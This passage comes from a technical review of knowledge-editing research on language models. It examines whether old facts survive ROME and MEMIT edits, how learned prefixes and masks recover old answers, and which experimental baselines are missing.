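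The model's final answer would not be enough to decide this. Suppose that the plain question gives Rome 6 logits, Paris 4 and Madrid 0, and that the heads only copy, adding 3 logits to any city that the preceding text names:

| Preceding text | Rome | Paris | Madrid | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 0 | Rome |
| Names Paris | 6 | 7 | 0 | Paris |
| Names Madrid | 6 | 4 | 3 | Rome |

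The model returns to "Paris" but never answers "Madrid", even though the heads copy both words equally. The difference comes from the 4 logits that other components still give to "Paris". So the old fact can survive in the model and contribute to the reversion while the late heads only copy. The test has to compare how much each head adds to the logit for "Paris" after the first text and for "Madrid" after the second.

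The third answer also needs careful matching. Yu and colleagues found that models were less likely to adopt a city from the prompt if that city was common in the training data, so using an obscure city could lead to an overestimate of copying. The test would also need several prompt wordings, because in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital with the standard question but did so 95.0% of the time when the prompt began with "Of course".

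Studies of unedited models have run versions of this test many times, since a false answer in the prompt is a third answer. They show that it matters whether the prompt connects the false answer to the subject. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) found that sentences assigning a false answer to the subject almost always displaced the true answer. Vague sentences that only mentioned the false answer, such as a remark that official logs include an entry with that name, usually did not, although the instructions told the model to copy its answer from the text if possible.

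A passage about Toronto that never mentions the CTV network resembles the vague sentences. If the late heads only copied, such passages should rarely bring back the old answer, Toronto. Xie and colleagues kept only probes that had produced the old answer, so such passages may in fact bring it back only rarely. When they do, copying together with some remaining support for Toronto is a plausible explanation.

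Gu and colleagues gave edited models multiple-choice questions preceded by passages supporting a third answer, but they recorded only outputs and probabilities. None of the studies discussed here has measured how much late heads in an edited model contribute to a third answer.

### Blocking the view of the preceding text

Researchers could also stop the late heads from attending to the preceding text while leaving their attention to the subject unchanged. A head's contribution to the old answer should then disappear if it copies the answer from that text, but mostly remain if it extracts the answer from the subject's vector.

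*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) applied two forms of this intervention to eight copying heads in unedited models. One blocks attention to the preceding text, and the other deletes only the part of each head's output that comes from that text. The second is easier to interpret here. A head's attention weights normally add up to 1, so blocking attention to some tokens may shift weight to others, including the subject, and increase what the head extracts from it.

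Blocking attention had little effect on the correct answer. With a helpful text before the question, it lowered that answer's logit by 0.133 in one model and raised it by 0.003 in another. Eight heads evidently account for little of the benefit models get from such a text, so a test on edited models should include every late head that writes the old answer.

Some of Xie and colleagues' preceding texts are questions that name both the subject and the old answer. For these, the block should cover only the old answer, to prevent copying while still letting the model recall the fact from the subject's earlier mention in the prompt. Jin and colleagues found that models also recall facts this way, so blocking the whole question would prevent both.

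If text about Paris precedes the prompt, earlier attention may also have added "Paris" to the subject's vector at "Tower" before the late layers read it. A late head that cannot attend to the text would then still write "Paris" from "Tower", which would look like recall. The text about Madrid is a control for this. If the head also writes "Madrid" from "Tower" after that text, the answer came indirectly from the text.

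Xie and colleagues report no blocking of this kind. They zeroed whole heads, which removes the information a head reads from both the subject and the preceding text.

### A model that never knew the fact

Researchers could run the same prompts on a model that never learned the old fact. For example, they could invent a tower, use ROME to place it in Rome, and put text about Paris before the prompt. The late heads should write "Paris" about as strongly for the invented tower as for the Eiffel Tower if they copy it from the prompt, but not if they recall the old fact, because the model has no old fact about the invented tower.

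Unedited models readily repeat answers from the prompt that they did not already know. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), a version of Mamba, which does not use attention, repeated a planted true statement in all 14 cases where it had not known the fact. Among models that do use attention, the number of facts a model knew barely predicted whether it would repeat a planted falsehood. The prompts stated each claim directly, so these results show that copying does not depend on stored knowledge, but they do not show that models copy an answer the prompt merely mentions.

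As with the third answer, the comparison should use each head's contribution instead of the final output, because an invented tower starts without any support for Paris. Both cases should also use an edited model. Editing can change how a model weighs the prompt against its memory, even for facts that nobody edited, according to *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026). That result concerns long series of edits, and a single edit may have much less effect. No study discussed here has run this comparison on the late heads of edited models.

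### Text that points to the old answer without naming it

The closest existing evidence from edited models comes from tests in which the preceding text uses words linked to the old answer. If that text never names the answer, the model cannot copy it. In Park and colleagues' tests on Mistral, sentences with the old answer lowered editing success by 40.4%, while sentences with linked words lowered it by 18.2%. The larger drop from the old answer is consistent with copying, but linked words still caused a drop almost half as large.

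*SUIT* (2025) used the same prompts and found hardly any difference. MEMIT succeeded in 73.6% of cases after text with the old answer and 70.4% after text with linked words, while AlphaEdit succeeded in 88.6% and 87.9%. Part of the disagreement could come from scoring, since Park and colleagues count any mention of the old answer against the edit, and such a mention is more likely when the prompt contains that answer. In either case, a failed edit does not always mean that the old answer returned.

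Linked words can also bring back the old answer through a different fact. Park and colleagues' question about the iPhone brought back "Apple" as Tim Cook's employer. The prompt didn't contain "Apple", so there was nothing to copy, but the model also stores the fact that Apple makes the iPhone. A late head could have extracted "Apple" from the vector at "iPhone" without using anything the model had stored about Cook. Splitting the head's output by source token would show how much each name contributed to "Apple".

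## Does recovering an old answer show where it was stored?

After a Paris-to-Rome edit, researchers can make a model answer "Paris" again in several ways. They often go on to draw conclusions about storage, but the argument involves four separate claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The old answer is recoverable | Some change to the input or the weights makes the edited model answer "Paris" |
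| The model still encodes the old fact | "Paris" returns although the change supplies no information about the tower, and more often than in a model that never learned the fact |
| A component transmits the answer | Changing the component's output on a prompt changes whether the model answers "Paris" |
| A component stores the fact | The component's own weights link the tower to Paris, and the link fails when only those weights change |

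Xie and colleagues' probes show that the old answer can be recovered, but they are weak evidence that the model encodes it, because the added text contains the answer. Zhang and colleagues' two-step questions are better evidence, because GPT-J often gave the old answer to questions that never named the edited subject. Causal tracing and ablating late heads support claims about transmission. Storage is the hardest to establish, because removing a component's weights also stops it from passing on what other components store.

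*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from reliably recalling it, based only on the model's behaviour. A model encodes a fact if it reproduces it in at least one context, for example when it continues a source text cut off just before the answer. It knows the fact only if it answers correctly however the question is phrased. By this standard, an edit could leave a fact encoded but no longer known. However, an edited model's reproducing the old answer can't count as evidence if the context already contains that answer, and the standard doesn't address which weights encode the fact.

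### Tracing a fact and choosing where to edit

If a layer stores a fact, one would expect edits of that fact to work best there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, from the first to the last, and calculated a rewrite score for each edit:

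rewrite score = (P'(o*) − P(o*)) / (1 − P(o*))

P(o*) is the new answer's probability before the edit and P'(o*) is its probability afterwards, so a score of 1 means the edited model assigns the new answer a probability of 1. They compared this score with the causal tracing effect at the same layer, which they measured by restoring MLP outputs in windows of five layers.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

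These figures partly reflect how well ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship when they used paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, GPT-2 XL, or the ZsRE dataset.

They also tried other editing tasks, including one that lowered the old answer's probability without installing a new answer. This task is the most relevant to the old fact, because erasing should work best where the fact is stored. Yet across all tasks and four editing methods, tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance. It helped most in a task that used the same noisy subject as the tracing.

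Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that other layers have accumulated. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the edited layer stored the old fact. In their view, tracing shows which vectors carry information about the answer, not where to intervene. Tracing results therefore support claims about how information is transmitted.

### How an intervention can open an unused route

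Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an intervention can work in a place that normally plays no part in the answer. Their simplest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values and combines them to get x back:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

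Now suppose a researcher runs the network with x = 1 and patches in values from a run with x = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have transferred the input, although it never changed h₃. Instead, the difference in h₁ between the two runs changed h₂, and h₂ changed the output through what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

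MLP modules have many dimensions available for such pathways. In GPT-2 small, the key vector has 3,072 coordinates and the module's output has only 768, so the matrix W maps a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions of the key to zero. Directions in this subspace can serve as h₁.

Makelov and colleagues then trained directions to change the model's factual answers. For example, patching along one direction from a prompt about the Colosseum into one about the Eiffel Tower changed the answer from Paris to Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that W maps to zero. Patching the module's whole key vector also had almost no effect, so the module did not normally determine which of the two answers the model gave.

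They also connected these patches to ROME. Removing a key's component along a direction v, which need not have length 1, changes the module's output to

W(k − v(vᵀk)) = (W − Wvvᵀ)k

The right-hand side is the output of a matrix with a rank-one change. In experiments on GPT-2 XL, some interventions of this kind had nearly the same effect as ROME edits in layers 20 to 35. Removing the part of v that W maps to zero lowered all rewrite scores to below 0.001. A ROME edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the matrix stores the fact. The evidence is less direct for layers 13 to 17, which MEMIT edits in this model.

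Makelov and colleagues do not count this against ROME, since an edit is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for dormant pathways can reject genuine ones. In the small network, (0, 0, 1) is the obvious correct direction because h₃ carries the input, but the output weights ignore part of it. Without that part, the patch produces 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would class the direction as an illusion. This is a good objection to relying on that test alone, but it doesn't affect the result with the whole key vector, because nothing is removed from that vector.

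Wang and Veitch (2025) found a similar problem with attention heads in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They studied truthfulness rather than single facts, and used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B. A simple intervention on these heads improved truthfulness much more than it did on random heads. But when the researchers optimised the intervention, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and about as well as training the whole model. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and five were as effective.

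These results matter for recovery because researchers also use optimisation to find the masks and input prefixes that restore old answers. A mask may restore "Paris" by acting on a part of the model that never stored it. But the answer must still come from somewhere. In the patch from the Colosseum prompt, that prompt supplied "Rome". A mask trained on other facts contains nothing specific about the Eiffel Tower, so "Paris" presumably comes from the model itself. Dormant pathways therefore cast more doubt on where the fact is stored than on whether the model still encodes it.

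### Comparing circuits before and after an edit

*Circuit-Diff* (September 2026) is an attempt to use edits to find the components involved in a fact. Friedman and Song edited Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT and compared the model's computation on the same prompt before and after the edit. They represented the computation with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the MLP modules' outputs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. This produces a graph of how the active features contribute to one another and to the answer.

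A feature that is active only before the edit may represent the old answer, and one that is active only afterwards may represent the new one. However, a single edit changes much of the graph. Across 500 CounterFact edits, 94.4% of the features in the average edited graph counted as new, and 27.2% of those in the unedited graph had disappeared. Friedman and Song therefore used prompts about other subjects to estimate how much activations change for unrelated reasons. After they discarded changes below that level, 14.0% of the features remained candidates for the new answer and 3.2% for the old one.

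Friedman and Song tested the selected features by changing their values in the unedited model, using 24 edits. For comparison, they changed the same number of features chosen only for their influence on the answer. The top 5% of features for the new answer raised its logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the comparison set. The features for the old answer lowered its logit by 42.4, only slightly more than the comparison set's 41.3. After the filter for unrelated changes, the old-answer features lowered it by 24.8, compared with 35.3 for the comparison set. These changes are all large partly because Friedman and Song report each set at its most effective strength.

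Comparing the two graphs therefore helps find features that promote the new answer, but for the old answer it works no better than examining the unedited model alone. The transcoder also describes edited models less accurately because it was trained only on the unedited one. A score for how well it can replace the MLP modules fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on prompts about other subjects.

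In the Paris-to-Rome example, the features that disappeared were mostly at the final position in layers 15 to 25. A feature can disappear because its input has changed, even if the weights that produce it stay the same. So the comparison shows which features stopped transmitting "Paris" on this prompt, but not where the model stored the link between Paris and the tower.

### Restoring old answers with a learned prefix

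Most methods for reversing edits change the weights again. Baser and colleagues (November 2026) kept the edited weights fixed and trained a prefix of 16 vectors to put before the prompt. The vectors have the same form as word embeddings but need not match any real words. The same prefix serves all facts, so it can't simply contain the answer to each question.

Training used 1,000 edited CounterFact facts and minimised

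L = L_rec + L_pref + 0.1 L_flu + L_dist

The recovery term L_rec rewards a high probability for the old answer. The preference term is

L_pref = −log σ(2ℓ(o) − 2ℓ(o*) − 0.5)

where ℓ is an answer's average log-probability per token and σ is the logistic function. It rewards the model for preferring the old answer to the new one. L_flu penalises changes to the model's predictions on ordinary sentences, and L_dist pulls its predictions towards those of the unedited model. Baser and colleagues need the unedited model for training, but not when they use the prefix.

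They then tested the prefix on 1,000 other edited facts. A fact counts as recovered if the edited model's top prediction matches the unedited model's. The table gives the percentages recovered, with ranges over five editing methods. The last column is for prefixes of 16 ordinary text tokens, which the researchers found with an automated search.

| Model | Learned vectors | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|
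| GPT-2 XL | 72–80 | 50–56 |
| GPT-J | 74–82 | 43–55 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 78–86 | 44–48 |

The vectors averaged 80.07% and the text 49.0%. In the same tests, the shared mask recovered about 73%. Prefixes trained on models edited with one method also recovered an average of about 79% of facts in models edited with another. Some transfer is expected, because the five methods (MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT and CoME) edit the same layers, compute keys and values in the same way, and differ only in how they form the weight change.

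Even a single prefix vector recovered between 54% and 58% of facts after MEMIT edits, and two vectors recovered at least 70%, so the prefix seems to mostly make a general change to how the model processes the prompt. As a side effect, the 16-vector prefix nearly doubled perplexity on ordinary text in GPT-J and raised it by 74% in GPT-2 XL, but by only 7% in Llama3.

*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that edited models can also return to old answers when the same text is split into tokens differently. Both results show that old answers can be recovered without further changes to the weights.

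### What the prefix does inside the model

Like other preceding text, the prefix can weaken the edit by changing the keys. Baser and colleagues measured this for MEMIT edits by summing the length of ΔWk over the edited layers. They also compared the edited and unedited models' vectors at the final position after the last layer.

| Model | Reduction in the edit write | Similarity without prefix | Similarity with prefix in both models |
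|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 0.80 | 0.993 |
| GPT-J | 87% | 0.68 | 0.991 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 64% | 0.66 | 0.987 |

With the prefix, the edited model thus processes the prompt almost as if it had not been edited. Under the logit lens, the old answer regains support in the later layers, at about the same depth as in the unedited model. Its final log-probability is higher than in the unedited model without the prefix.

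With the prefix, the edit write fell by a similar amount whether or not the old answer returned, so a weaker write is not enough to explain recovery. In some of the failures, the remaining write may still have been strong enough to produce the new answer. In others, the prefix may have disabled the edit but led the model to a third answer. The recovery score counts both as failures.

Baser and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses "do not establish a causal mechanism". They could test whether the weaker write is necessary for recovering the old answer by keeping the prefix in the prompt while restoring the keys from a run without it. This would return the edit to full strength, so if the old answer still appeared, the prefix would have to be supporting it in some other way.

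The measurements can't show where the old fact is stored. The prefix shrinks only the edit's contribution, ΔWk, and the original matrix W still contributes its own output, so the old answer could come from the edited matrices, other MLP modules or attention heads.

### The same prefix in unedited models

Baser and colleagues also put the prefixes before prompts to unedited models, where there was no edit to disable. A language model judged whether each continuation gave the correct answer. On average, the prefixes raised the share of correct answers from 35.8% to 55.1%. The ranges in this table are for prefixes trained on the five editing methods, in per cent:

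| Model | Correct without prefix | Correct with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.7 | 23.4–47.0 |
| GPT-J | 33.0 | 51.5–62.1 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 52.8 | 62.9–77.3 |

The prefix therefore makes correct answers more likely in general, not only in edited models, and this effect may explain some of its success in edited models. Part of the improvement seems to come from models giving the answer at once instead of writing something else first. When Baser and colleagues counted only continuations that began with the reference answer, the average rose much more, from 21.1% to 50.9%.

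These figures are hard to reconcile with the recovery scores. In unedited Llama3, the prefix trained on MEMIT edits raised the share of continuations that began with the reference answer from 29.1% to 71.8%, so it must have changed the start of the continuation for at least 42.7% of prompts. If it had the same effect in the edited model, that model's top prediction could match that of the unedited model without the prefix for at most about 57% of prompts, but the reported figure is 84%.

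The two tests may have used different facts, or the prefix may work differently in edited and unedited models. Both models may also have received the prefix in the recovery test, in which case the 84% would measure how well the prefix disables the edit, rather than how often the model returned to its earlier answer. However, the paper's description suggests that only the edited model received the prefix.

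### Could the prefix have learned common answers?

The improvement in unedited models has two possible explanations. The prefix may help models retrieve facts that they encode but do not normally output, as Baser and colleagues interpret it, or it may have learned from its training facts which answers are common. Suppose 60% of the people in a set of questions about native languages are native French speakers. A prefix that favoured "French" whenever a prompt asked for a native language would restore the old answer for 60% of edits, without using anything the model had stored about those people.

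Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that learned prompts do exploit such patterns. They trained a few input vectors for each relation in BERT, an earlier language model, and tested them on facts about other subjects. Accuracy was 48.6% with these vectors, up from 31.1% with handwritten prompts. But French was the correct answer to 60% of the native-language questions in this test. Vectors trained for a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing, still produced some correct answers, usually by making the model give the most common answer.

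To see how much this mattered, Zhong and colleagues identified the questions that simple models could answer using only the training facts. Some of these models used patterns in names, such as the link between "BMW" in a car's name and its manufacturer. The learned vectors raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on these easier questions, but only from 24.3% to 33.0% on the rest. The vectors thus helped to retrieve some facts, but the gain was about four times as large on the questions that the training facts could answer.

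The same problem could affect the recovery of edited facts. Testing on held-out facts rules out memorised answers to individual questions, but not a preference for common answers. In the data for *One Mask to Rule Them All*, the 3,000 training facts have 2,986 different subjects but only 236 different old answers, so each old answer appears almost 13 times on average. The test facts have 204 different old answers, many of which probably also appear in the training facts.

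Common answers are probably not the whole explanation. The shared mask also reversed most edits in relations absent from its training, where it could not have learned which answers were common. However, its 59% success rate in LLaMA-3.2 is weak evidence, because the measure compares only two answers, and a model that had lost both and was guessing might score about 50%. Some answers, such as country names, may also be common in several relations.

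The mask also affects unedited models differently from the prefix. In Baser and colleagues' tests, the mask lowered the share of correct answers in 14 of 15 cases. If it had mainly learned common answers, it would probably have raised this share substantially in at least some cases. Deleting the strongest components of the edited matrix provides even stronger evidence, because it restores many old outputs without any training on old answers.

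### Missing baselines

The most useful baseline would be a model that never learned the facts. Researchers could train a small model on text that omits a chosen set of facts, and a second model on the same text with those facts added. They would then edit both models to give the same new answers and apply the same recovery method to each. If the method produced the true answers for 80% of facts in the second model and 30% in the first, up to 30 points of the 80 could come from common answers and clues in names. Only the other 50 would be evidence that the second model still encoded the facts. Neither Baser and colleagues nor Holmov and colleagues report such a comparison.

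A simpler baseline would always predict the most common old answer for the relation, or use only the words in the subject's name. For Baser and colleagues' measure, the baseline should predict the unedited model's most common first word, because that word may not be part of a correct answer. If many continuations begin with "the", a prefix can match them without recovering anything about the subject. It would also help to report results separately for unseen relations and for old answers absent from training.

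Another control would train a prefix only to weaken the edit, without rewarding old answers. Baser and colleagues removed individual terms from their objective, but never the recovery term. If a prefix trained only to reduce ΔWk restored the old answers nearly as often, common answers from the training set could not explain the result.

A control for claims about location has to vary where researchers intervene. Wang and Veitch's results suggest training the same kind of mask on matrices that the edit did not change. If those masks reversed edits just as well, a successful mask on the edited matrix would not show where the model stores the old fact. Researchers could also set the edited matrices to zero while the prefix is in the prompt. If the model still gave the old answers much more often than a model that never learned the facts, weights outside those matrices would have to encode those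 facts.
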